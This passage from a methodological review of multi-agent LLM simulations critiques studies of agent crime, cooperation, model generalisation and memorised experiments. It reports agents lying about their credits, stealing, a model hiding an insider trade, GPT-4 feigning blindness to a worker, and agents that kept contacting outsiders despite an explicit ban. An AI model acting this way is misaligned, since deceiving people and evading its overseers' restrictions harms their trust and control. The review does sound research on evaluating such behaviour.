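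Whether results are "consistent" also depends on how the researchers classify a town. Under their written criteria, a town collapses if fewer than half of its agents are still operating before the end. The GPT-5-mini and mixed towns both met that definition, but the researchers labeled the first "dysfunction", a category that requires an intact population, and the second "complexity". Two runs could easily end differently and still receive the same label.

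### Did Claude agents learn to steal?

The study's most striking claim is about "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. In the announcement, Emergence AI writes that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. It concludes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is a comparison of each model's violations, as a share of its actions, in the mixed town and in its own town:

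| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Their violations | Rate in the mixed town | Rate in its own town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 3 | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok | 3 | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude | 2 | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

All three Claude violations came from one agent, Kade, in one episode on day 10. Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, broke no rules.

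This episode refutes the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never steals in this simulator, but it is very weak evidence of drift. One of two Claude agents offended in the mixed town and none of ten did in the Claude town. Even if all 12 agents were independent, a single offender would be in the mixed town by chance one time in six. Comparing Kade's actions in the two towns is also inconclusive. If Kade committed violations at its mixed-town rate of 3 in 4,122 actions, its 1,826 actions in the Claude town would include no violations about 26% of the time.

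The episode looks more like retaliation than learning. Both thefts were from the agent that had burned Kade's home, and Kade committed no violations in the rest of the run. An agent that had learned a new norm would probably have stolen from others too. Nobody set any fires in the Claude town, so the Claude agents there never faced the same provocation.

Grok's tenfold drop is a more promising lead, but it has several possible explanations. The three Grok agents in the mixed town had only three of the ten roles, while the figure for the Grok town averages over all ten. Agents in the Grok town were also surrounded by others that retaliated immediately, which could raise the rate without any change in norms. Finally, the paper lists the mixed town's Grok model only as "grok-4-1-fast", so those agents may not have used the same non-reasoning version as the Grok town.

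Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of a "low-violation majority". A few paragraphs later, they call the same population a "high-violation majority" when they praise the Claude agents for continuing their research. The first description is more accurate because eight of the ten agents committed fewer than ten violations each. If the majority can be described either way, its influence could explain almost any result.

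They also treat the shape of the mixed town's crime curve, which rose quickly and then levelled off, as the empirical basis for drift, and suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. According to the company's announcement, the curve levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Those deaths are enough to explain the levelling off.

### Two crime totals for one town

The announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the violations in the paper's breakdown by agent add up to 237. Neither document explains the difference.

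A broader definition of crime in the announcement could explain the discrepancy. Gizmodo noticed that the experiment didn't seem to define a crime, and the paper later defined one as a successful punch, theft or arson. But the breakdown also seems to use a broader definition, because Kade's three violations include a threat, which leaves two crimes under the paper's definition. The two documents may also describe different runs, since each reports one representative run and nothing shows that it is the same one.

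The counts of Flora's arsons are also inconsistent. The breakdown lists 28 and an appendix gives 56, exactly twice as many. The appendix also reports 12 on day 12 alone, and on day 10 Kade had accused Flora of burning 27 buildings. If the 12 and the 27 are both right, 28 is too low.

These differences affect the conclusions. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91%. If the true total is 352 and other agents committed the missing 115, the pair's share falls to 61%. Someone with the released logs could probably settle this by counting the successful calls to three tools. Until then, I would rely on how the towns rank by number of crimes, but not on any rate from the mixed town.

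### Checking a classifier against the ledger

An agent can also break the rules of decent behaviour by lying, which leaves no record of a special tool. To find lies, Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50 and flag those that looked deceptive. They then compared the flags with the ledger, the platform's record of every credit transfer, and with other logs:

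| Town | Flagged | Confirmed | Not deception | Impossible to check | Set aside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check confirmed 39 of 81 flags, or 48%. In a typical confirmed case, an agent tells its neighbours it has no credits left and will soon shut down, while the ledger shows unspent credits. The false alarms include agents' truthful reports of a theft, which the classifier labelled as fabricated accusations. The 11 flags set aside come from experiments in which Claude agents spread false claims to see how others would react.

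Half of the flags in the Grok town were wrong and none in the Claude town were, so the raw counts would have distorted any comparison between towns. Before the check, the Claude and mixed towns looked almost equally deceptive. Afterwards, the Claude town had one and a half times as many cases as the mixed town, or well over twice as many with the experiments included.

Akkil and colleagues conclude that the Claude town, which had no crimes, was also the worst at honesty. The evidence that Claude agents lied for credits is solid, because what they told the others doesn't match the ledger. The evidence that their town was the worst is much weaker, because the classifier counts a lie told to five neighbours as five cases, and all 29 Claude flags come from about six episodes. The Claude town also lasted nearly four times as long as the Grok town, and it had about 0.12 confirmed lies per agent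 per day, compared with about 0.10 in the Grok town.

The check covered only actions that the classifier had flagged, so it couldn't find lies that the classifier missed. The classifier probably missed some, because it read at most 300 characters of detail per action, and when a request failed, the software recorded the whole batch of 50 as innocent. To estimate how many, someone would have to check a random sample of the unflagged actions. The check's results are also inconsistent, because they give a total of 12 confirmed lies in the mixed town but attribute ten to Gemini agents and count all three Grok flags as correct, which makes 13.

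### From a stated limit to a headline

Akkil and colleagues write in their limitations section that they make "no statistical claims about model rankings" and that their observations are illustrations, not causal claims about the models. They add that they chose cheaper versions of the models, so the companies' flagship models may behave differently.

The rest of their writing is less careful. When they define the crime measure, they make the causal claim that a high count under identical rules shows a propensity that comes from the model rather than the environment. In the announcement, Emergence AI reports a "fundamental trade-off" between creativity and stability based on one town, which had both the richest conversations and the most violence.

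News coverage reported the ranking without its limits. In a Fortune story, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo (2026) wrote in the headline that "Claude was the safest" and did not mention that there were repeat runs or that the ranking relied on only one run. IBTimes UK's headline, *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*, presented the outcome as something Grok had caused. At Euronews, Desmarais (2026) extended the outcome to "advanced AI agents", although the models were the cheap ones.

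The study also appears in a database of AI incidents maintained by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* classifies it as an incident with "real realized harm" because the agents harmed virtual communities and property. A second entry, OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation*, lists the type of harm as "Physical (death)", so anyone who counts deaths in the database could include ten deleted programs. It also credits Gemini with maintaining order, although Gemini's town had 683 crimes. An AI system wrote the text of both entries, which carry a notice that they don't represent the OECD's official views.

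### The critique of anecdotes

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had already described this pattern in studies of single agents. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such moments without counting the uninteresting signs or estimating how often a good combination would occur by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

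Their main example from AI is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much else the researcher contributed.

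The Emergence World prompts, which are public, contributed a good deal to the crime in the simulation. Every agent has a need for "influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, though it also states that violence is criminal. One agent's role description recommends "physical confrontations", and another's includes the instruction "Take what you can". Every town had these prompts, so they can't explain why the towns differed, but they weaken the claim that agents turn to crime when left to themselves.

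Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers publish examples together with how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances, and that they add control conditions. They argue that anecdotes aren't enough even when the concern is worst-case behaviour, because a single lie from a model may reflect either a lasting tendency or random variation. In the same way, one wrong "out" call can't show whether a tennis player is cheating or made a mistake.

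This is right about scheming, which is a claim about a tendency. It is less convincing about harm, because a random lie can do as much damage as a planned one. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would occur about 100 times in a million. Inc. Russia reports that in the follow-up to Emergence World, agents in the Claude town contacted people outside the simulation without being instructed to, and four replied. The agents kept trying through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their prompt. One such run is enough to show that a written ban can fail to stop an agent, whatever the reason.

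The critique therefore doesn't rule out existence claims if researchers keep them narrow. One of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticise is about a model that traded on an insider tip and hid it. Its researchers call the study an "existence proof" and draw no conclusion about likelihood. That label is correct, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that a caveat in a paper doesn't prevent others from citing it as firmer evidence.

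### What averages hide

The best argument for close study is that it finds things nobody thought to measure. The Gemini agents in the mixed town had an average violation rate of 4.2%, but the three agents' individual rates were 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. A researcher who saw only the average would look for a property of Gemini and would not think to ask why the same model behaved so differently in three roles. Similarly, the Claude town would have received a perfect safety score if the score were based on crimes, and someone had to read the messages to find agents begging for credits they didn't need.

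AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes the habits of one model in a long-running project in which agents pursue open-ended goals. The agent miscalculated a pause and was inactive for a whole launch day. Later, when told to stop promoting its work, it wrote a text of 239 chapters in one morning. Neither event would have been visible in its follower count. Together with the model's other habits, these events suggest that it tends to produce a lot of output whether or not the output serves the goal. Other researchers could test this by blocking an agent's main task many times and measuring what it does next.

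Akkil and colleagues go further and argue that what agents produce is a better unit of measurement than any average. Their example is a blog post in which the agent Lovely analysed 2,110 logged actions, cited earlier articles by other agents and registered four predictions with probabilities. The post shows that an agent can do this, but the mixed town produced 211 blog posts, and one can't show whether the others were similar. Counting how many cited earlier work would be an easy way to check.

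Close study is most useful when an experiment follows it, as when Fish and colleagues put worries about price wars into their pricing agents' plans. A similar experiment could test why Kade steals. A researcher could save the mixed town just before Flora first burns Kade's home, then restart it many times in three versions: Flora burns Kade's home, burns another agent's home, or burns nothing. If Kade steals only when its own home burns, the cause is retaliation. If it steals just as often when another agent's home burns, it becomes much more plausible that Kade picks up norms from its neighbours.

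## Generalising from several models to others

A study that runs the same simulation on four models can support a claim about those models, for example that rewriting a persona as a list sharply lowered cooperation in three of them but hardly changed it in the fourth. It can also support a claim about language-model agents in general, including models that nobody tested. More runs strengthen the first claim but barely strengthen the second, which depends on the number of models.

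### Fixed and random effects

Statisticians distinguish the two claims by treating the models as fixed or random effects. With fixed effects, the tested models are the only ones of interest, and the uncertainty comes from variation between runs. With random effects, the tested models are a sample from a larger population, and the analysis also estimates how much models in that population differ. If *K* models have *R* runs each, the variance of the average effect has the same form as the one for wordings:

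Var(average) = σ²_model / K + σ²_run / (K × R)

The first term can be reduced only by studying more models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) therefore treats the model as the experimental unit in any comparison of several models.

Entering the model as a random effect doesn't by itself justify a claim about models in general. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models for a memory error and found that one type of conversation memory cut the odds of that error by 83%. The result held when the analysis treated the six models as a sample, although the paper acknowledges that six are too few to estimate precisely how much models differ. The analysis used a random intercept, which lets each model have its own error rate but assumes that memory changes the odds by the same factor in every model. The interval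 around the effect (a cut of 77% to 88%) is narrow because there were 1,728 trials, and it doesn't account for differences in the effect between models. A claim that memory helps models in general needs a random slope, which lets the effect vary from model to model.

### Predicting a fifth model

In May, Ye and colleagues reported the four effects of the list as gaps of 76, 77, 36 and 1 percentage points, without saying whether each was an increase or a decrease. The signed figures in the October study by Ye and colleagues confirm that all four are decreases, so it makes sense to average them.

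The four gaps have a mean of 47.5 points and a standard deviation *s* of about 36. A 95% prediction interval for the gap in one more model is:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/K)

The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's difference from the average, and the 1/K accounts for the error in the estimated average. With four models, *t* is 3.18, and the interval is 47.5 ± 130, or −82 to 177. Cooperation can't change by more than 100 points, so the only possible results this interval excludes are increases of more than 82 points.

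Extra runs would barely help. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2's gap is about ±13 points. If the other three gaps are equally uncertain, an unlimited number of runs would narrow the prediction interval by only about two points on each side. Extra models help more, but mainly with the average. These are the margins if the standard deviation stayed at 36:

| Models tested | Margin for the average over all models | Margin for one new model |
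| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | ±58 | ±130 |
| 6 | ±38 | ±101 |
| 10 | ±26 | ±86 |
| 20 | ±17 | ±78 |

The last column can't fall below about ±71, because models really differ by that much. With four models, even the interval for the average includes zero.

The calculation assumes that gaps follow a normal distribution. Four values are too few to establish this, and it can't be exactly true because gaps can't exceed 100 points. A rougher method avoids the assumption by using only the order of the gaps. If all five models come from the same population in no particular order, the fifth model's gap is equally likely to take any rank among the five. It therefore has a 40% chance of falling outside the observed range of 1 to 77 points. A researcher would need to observe 39 models for the range of their gaps to contain the next model's gap 95% of the time.

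### Why models are not a random sample

Both methods treat the tested models as random draws from a population, but researchers usually choose models that are well known, affordable and easy to access. Models also share training data, and many share a developer or descend from the same base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or base architecture, or if both are accurate overall. A study that tests only the best models may therefore include less variety than readers would expect from the number of models tested.

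Errors can overlap heavily even between models from different developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By the design-effect formula, the three models together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper compares this correlation with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

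Multiple-choice tests avoid that problem because models can choose different wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Fifteen models that were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors would reach about 98% by majority vote.

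The evidence on open-ended writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models' answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the baseline was the similarity between answers to different prompts, and that almost any two relevant answers look alike by that standard. It also criticises the lack of a human comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes one, and finds that most pairs of models write more similar answers than pairs of people do. Similarity was 0.857 between answers from one model and 0.750 between models, so switching models adds more variety than sampling the same model again.

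Models that write alike or make the same mistakes can still behave differently in a game, as the gaps of 77 points and 1 point show. A prediction depends on whether models share the effect under study. If they share it because they have a common lineage, the prediction interval still works for another model of that lineage, which has the shared part of the effect too. It fails for a model from outside the lineage, because a sample of related models can't show how far unrelated ones differ. Future models may count as unrelated, since developers change their data and training methods with each generation.

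### Results that held across families, and results that reversed

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Some results were consistent across the models. For example, every model scored between 0.62 and 0.85 in games that reward players for coordinating. Cooperation varied widely, from 1.5% of choices (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6).

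Cooperation even moved in opposite directions over time at different developers. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. A researcher who tested only one company's models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about newer models in general.

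Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability does. This may be true on average, but it is little help in predicting how a new model from OpenAI or Google will behave, because cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. Twenty of the 25 models also come from three developers. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another as well as programmed strategies, while nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the programs. The models compared within the mini and Flash lines had the same opponents, but Anthropic's small and large models did not, so the gap of about 30 points between them may partly reflect whom they played.

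A result found in several models can be weaker in others, as happened with the effect of reasoning training on cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperate less than non-reasoning ones in all four families it tested, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports more free-riding by reasoning models in public goods games. But in Affonso's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% to 40% of the time with or without its reasoning mode, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without. This may be because Affonso's models wrote out some reasoning before they chose even with the mode off.

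Agreement among four model families is limited evidence that other families behave the same way. Even if the four were a random sample, as many as 53% of families could behave differently, by the same bound that applies to runs in which a behaviour never appears. With three families the figure is 63%, which is the limit for *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), where 92% of Claude agents, 100% of Llama agents and 95% of Nova agents followed the same type of strategy. The paper also notes that it did not vary the agents' personas or preferences, which might explain the uniformity.

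A result can also hold for every model in one game and fail in another. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put teams of five agents in an orchard where apples regrow only near other apples. None of the eight models they tested kept the orchard alive for a full trial. But GPT-4o had preserved the fish stock in every run of GovSim's fishery game. The difference may come from the rules rather than the models, since agents could talk in the fishery but not in the orchard.

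### Why populations of one model do not predict mixed ones

Most of these studies fill each simulation with copies of one model. In practice, agents built on different models are likely to meet, and then even the ranking of models can change. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, all-GPT-4o groups earned more than groups of agents built only on o1, an early reasoning model. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents because they benefited from GPT-4o's cooperation while cooperating less themselves. They also made the GPT-4o agents less cooperative over time.

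When agents respond to each other, averaging results from single-model groups is an unreliable way to predict how a mixed group will behave. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated in the first round. After that, it cooperated 92.8% of the time if its opponent had just cooperated and 4.5% if its opponent had just defected. GPT-5 Nano cooperated at most about 2% of the time in either case. If each agent responded only to its opponent's last move, two Opus agents would cooperate in about 76% of choices over ten rounds and two Nano agents in about 1%, for an average of 38%. A mixed pair would cooperate in only about 8%, because Opus would rarely cooperate after the first round. These estimates are rough because the response rates combine several games and opponents.

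Guo and colleagues observed a similar breakdown. In single-model teams, Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard productive much longer than the other models did. But a mixed team of Opus and four other models emptied the orchard as quickly as the weaker models' single-model teams did. Opus had learned not to wait, writing in one of its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

The same mixture of models had a different outcome in the second game, where apples grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river. Opus kept cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Opus team, but Opus earned far less than it had among copies of itself. One cooperative agent was therefore enough to maintain the river, though it had not been enough to maintain the orchard in the first game. The exact sizes of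 these effects are uncertain because the mixed experiment used only three seeds, too few for each of the five models to take a turn in each of the five starting positions.

### Separating the model from the persona

If each model in a mixed population has a different persona, researchers can't tell whether the model or the persona caused a difference in behaviour. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, solved this by giving the same personas to different models in runs with the same seed. They simulated a social network with five open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters, each from a different developer, and took the personas from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In each run, they divided the agents equally between two, three or four models.

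The outcome was the number of comments an agent received per post. This is how much of its variance the model and the persona explained:

| Models in each run | Agents | Runs | Seeds | Explained by model | Explained by persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 5 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 3 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 24 | 2 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Agents built on gpt-oss-20b received on average 1.42 times their proportional share of comments, while those built on Magistral-Small received less than theirs. The same persona got 11.5 comments per post with gpt-oss and 8.9 with Magistral. Rotating the personas never changed the direction of either model's effect. The difference seems to come from what the agents write, because which model an agent used explained almost nothing more once the analysis included the style and length of the posts.

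A single-model population could not have shown this effect, because every comment would have gone to the same model. Popularity also depended on which other models were present. In two-model runs, including the other model's identity raised the explained variance in popularity from 10.2% to 27.8%.

Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the model's influence grows with the number of models in a run, but their data support this only weakly. The most popular and least popular models appear together in one of the ten possible pairs, three of the ten trios and every four-model run. The share of variance explained by the model would therefore rise even if each model's appeal stayed the same. A fairer comparison would set the four-model runs against only the pairs and trios that contain both models.

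Whether the model matters more than the persona also depends on which models are included. The researchers repeated the analysis of the two- and three-model runs five times each, leaving out a different model each time. In two-model runs, the share explained by an agent's own model ranged from 2.3% without GLM-4 to 25.2% without Magistral. In three of the ten repeats, persona explained more than the agent's own model. The popularity of gpt-oss among these five models is well established, but five models are too few to determine how much the choice of model matters in general.

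### Choosing models for a study

Spreading a fixed number of runs over more models usually strengthens a general claim. Suppose a researcher has 120 runs for each of two conditions, models differ as much as in the persona example, and every model's runs vary as much as GPT-5.2's. The standard error of the average effect is then about 18 points with four models and 30 runs per model in each condition, and about 11 points with 12 models and ten runs. The result for each model is less precise when the runs are spread out, so a study of one particular model should concentrate its runs on that model.

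The models should differ in ways that could plausibly change the result:

- **Family.** Models from several developers come first, because four sizes of one model may share most of their training. A developer with many models should not dominate the average.
- **Size.** A small and a large model from the same generation of one family show whether the effect depends on size.
- **Generation.** An older and a newer model of similar size show whether the effect is growing or disappearing, preferably in two families, since OpenAI's and Google's trends went in opposite directions.
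- **Reasoning.** The best comparison is one model with its reasoning mode on and off. Comparing two different models would mix the effect of reasoning with everything else that separates them.

To support a claim about mixed populations, a study needs both single-model and mixed groups, and it needs to rotate the models through every persona and starting position. It should also vary the mixtures, so that one unusually popular or selfish model doesn't determine the result.

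The report should give the size and sign of each model's effect and repeat the main analysis leaving out one model family at a time. A stricter test is to hold one family back, register a prediction based on the others, and run the held-back models last. A newly released model works especially well for this because the researchers can't have adjusted their prompts to it.

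## Whether agents respond to the situation or repeat known experiments

A language model trained on accounts of a famous experiment may reproduce its result from memory. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, in a simulation, this is difficult to distinguish from agents influencing one another. Testing more models does not solve the problem, because most of them were trained on the same literature.

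*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) measures how often models recognise the experiments they take part in. Six recent models read the instructions from published simulations and were asked to infer what each simulation was testing. They were right 65.2% of the time overall, and about 84% of the time for strategic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. An earlier test with older models gave 50.8%, but it covered 39 papers instead of 350, so the choice of papers may explain part of the increase.

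A model that recognises an experiment doesn't necessarily use what it knows about it. The best evidence that models sometimes do comes from a simulation of social balance, the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that groups of three tend towards stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt stated who liked whom, 60.7% of groups ended up balanced, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, 34.4% of groups ended up balanced. Simple errors may explain part of this drop, since an agent that misjudges who dislikes whom can't balance the group even if it tries to.

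### The naming-game dispute

The naming game that Downes and colleagues rebuilt comes from *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). That study aimed to learn about AI agents themselves, not to use them as stand-ins for people. In its main version, 24 agents are paired at random and choose from ten letters instead of two. Both partners gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent sees only its own last five interactions and isn't told that it belongs to a larger group. With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use the same letter.

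Groups also developed preferences that their members lacked at the start. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama-3.1 agents with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By their third interaction, they picked it 56.3% of the time. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, but an agent with the same history and the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Such differences build up over many interactions, so groups favour M.

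Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. The first is that the simulation's code makes agents keep only the last letter they matched on, so later agreement is trivial. This objection seems weak, because the prompt also lists failed interactions and agents act on them. Llama-3.1 agents that had matched on M and then met a partner playing Q switched to Q 84% of the time.

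Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is that the models had already learned about the experiment in training. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what to do after a match and how it would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice is best. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the results can't show whether the agents developed a convention or repeated their training data.

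They also doubt that disguising a game helps, because its structure remains recognisable. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* relies on this kind of disguise when it renames the actions Blue and Yellow. A new game would avoid the problem, but it would have to be worth studying.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models misunderstood which game they were playing. The researchers asked eight models, five times each, whether they faced one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. With a single partner, the best strategy is to keep the first letter that works. If all the players in a group of 24 did this, they would not reach consensus, because different pairs first match on different letters.

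They add that a minority of agents that always played another letter could overturn an established convention. Some Llama-3.1 groups abandoned their convention without such a minority. Agents reciting a known outcome would have kept the letter everyone already used.

The reply is convincing about the group but less convincing about the individual agents. They may well have learned from their training text to repeat a choice that succeeded and to copy their partner's choice after a failure. That rule would be enough to produce both the consensus and the minority's victories, but only if the agents interact. A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), found that the outcome also depends non-linearly on group size. Recalling a known result would not explain this if agents don't know how large their group is, as in the original game.

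Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that agents may be repeating known experiments when they play the ultimatum game, where one player offers a split of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. In informal tests in early 2024, most models cited published research as the basis for their choices. Unlike the naming game, the ultimatum game has a well-known human result that models could copy.

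In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people and 0% in the textbook solution. This evidence, from Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), contradicts the paper's own prediction that in well-known games models will retrieve the textbook solution while people deviate from it. Training text contains experimental findings as well as theory, so a model can recall either. Teo's suggestion to test models on games whose solutions they can't have read is more useful than the prediction.

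### Five games and twelve models

Bin Tareaf put that suggestion into practice in August 2026 with SILICA, an open-source set of five simulated environments. Twelve open models of at most 32 billion parameters completed 9,115 runs on one consumer graphics card. SILICA compares their behaviour with published human results, using equivalence tests where the human result is an average:

| Game | Human result | Models that matched it |
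| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | Cooperation rate of 20% to 50% | 0 of 12 |
| Public goods, first round | Players contribute about 50% of their points | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, last round | Contributions have fallen to about 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum game | Average offer of 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator game (the other player can't refuse) | Average gift of 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Naming game | A convention always forms | 10 of 12, in at least 90% of runs |

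In the public goods game, each of four agents receives 20 points a round. Every point an agent contributes gives each member 0.4 points, so the group gains but the contributor loses. The first-round matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent that always picks the middle of the range would also pass. Two of the eight matching models contributed exactly half in every run, whereas people's contributions vary.

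In the fifth environment, the 11–20 game, each agent asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that amount, plus 20 more if it asked for exactly one less than the other agent. SILICA has no pass mark for this game. Qwen3-32B's choices came closest to the human distribution.

In the prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation ranged from 0% in Qwen3-4B to 100% in five other models. No model was near the human range. Ten cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%.

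Many of the models failed to reproduce well-known findings about public goods games, which is evidence against recitation as a general explanation. One of the best-known findings is that contributions decline over time, yet they rose in seven of the 11 models and fell in only one. People also contribute more when they can pay to punish one another, but in four of the nine models where Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, agents contributed less when they could punish.

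Bin Tareaf also changed the set-up one factor at a time, using Ye and colleagues' distinction between representation and design. Of the representation-level comparisons, 8 of 71 were significant, compared with 56 of 111 design-level ones. Most of these comparisons had only ten runs on one side, so some of the 63 non-significant representation-level changes may have had effects too small to detect.

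Some of the eight effects were very large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama-3.1. Phi-3 had formed conventions in 90% of runs, but it formed none when the persona was shown as a table. Neither memory of an experiment nor attention to the payoffs explains why the order of a list matters so much.

### Fixed offers in the ultimatum game

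To separate memory from response to incentives, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour no longer paid. In the ordinary ultimatum game, both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. People still often reject offers below about a third of the total. In the altered game, the players split 100 points and a responder that rejects receives 40. The test then worked like this:

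1. **Find the offers that separate the two explanations.** A responder that copies people should reject offers below about a third. One that maximises its points should reject everything below 40. Only offers between 30 and 40 can distinguish them.
2. **Check whether responders receive such offers.** The same model played both roles, and in seven of nine models the proposer never made an offer in this range. The original runs therefore could not answer the question.
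3. **Replace the proposer with a fixed schedule.** Each responder received offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with 20 games for each. It played the whole schedule under both the ordinary and the altered payoffs.
4. **Compare the thresholds.** The threshold is the highest offer that the responder tends to reject. When rejection pays 40, it should be 37, the last offer on the schedule below 40.

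| Model | Threshold when rejection paid 40 |
| --- | --- |
| R1-Distill | 37, as the payoffs require |
| Qwen3-14B | Rose from 25 to 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rose from 33 to 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fell from 33 to 10 |
| Mistral-7B | Fell from 50 to 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30, with no threshold in the ordinary game |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma-2 | Did not move |
| Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama-3.1 | No threshold |

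Bin Tareaf concludes that only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, sets its threshold correctly. Qwen2.5-7B arguably does too, because it loses nothing by rejecting an offer of 40 when rejection also pays 40. That would not hold if its choices at other offers were erratic.

Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of a model repeating a threshold from known experiments. It rejected offers up to 30, as people tend to, but accepted 33 and 37 when rejecting would have paid more. Most of the other failures match neither how people play nor how a player would maximise its points. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have paid 40. A model can therefore ignore the payoffs without repeating an experiment, and an average rejection rate would not distinguish the two.

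SILICA also asked the models, outside the games, whether they recognised each experiment. Their answers did not predict how they played. This weakens Barrie and Törnberg's argument, which relies on questioning models, because a model can recognise an experiment without that affecting how it plays.

R1-Distill was the only model in the study trained to reason, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models. Most leading models now reason before they act, so the other eleven results may be a poor guide to how they behave. But one small reasoning model isn't enough to establish that reasoning explains the difference.

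### Shuffled lists in the naming game

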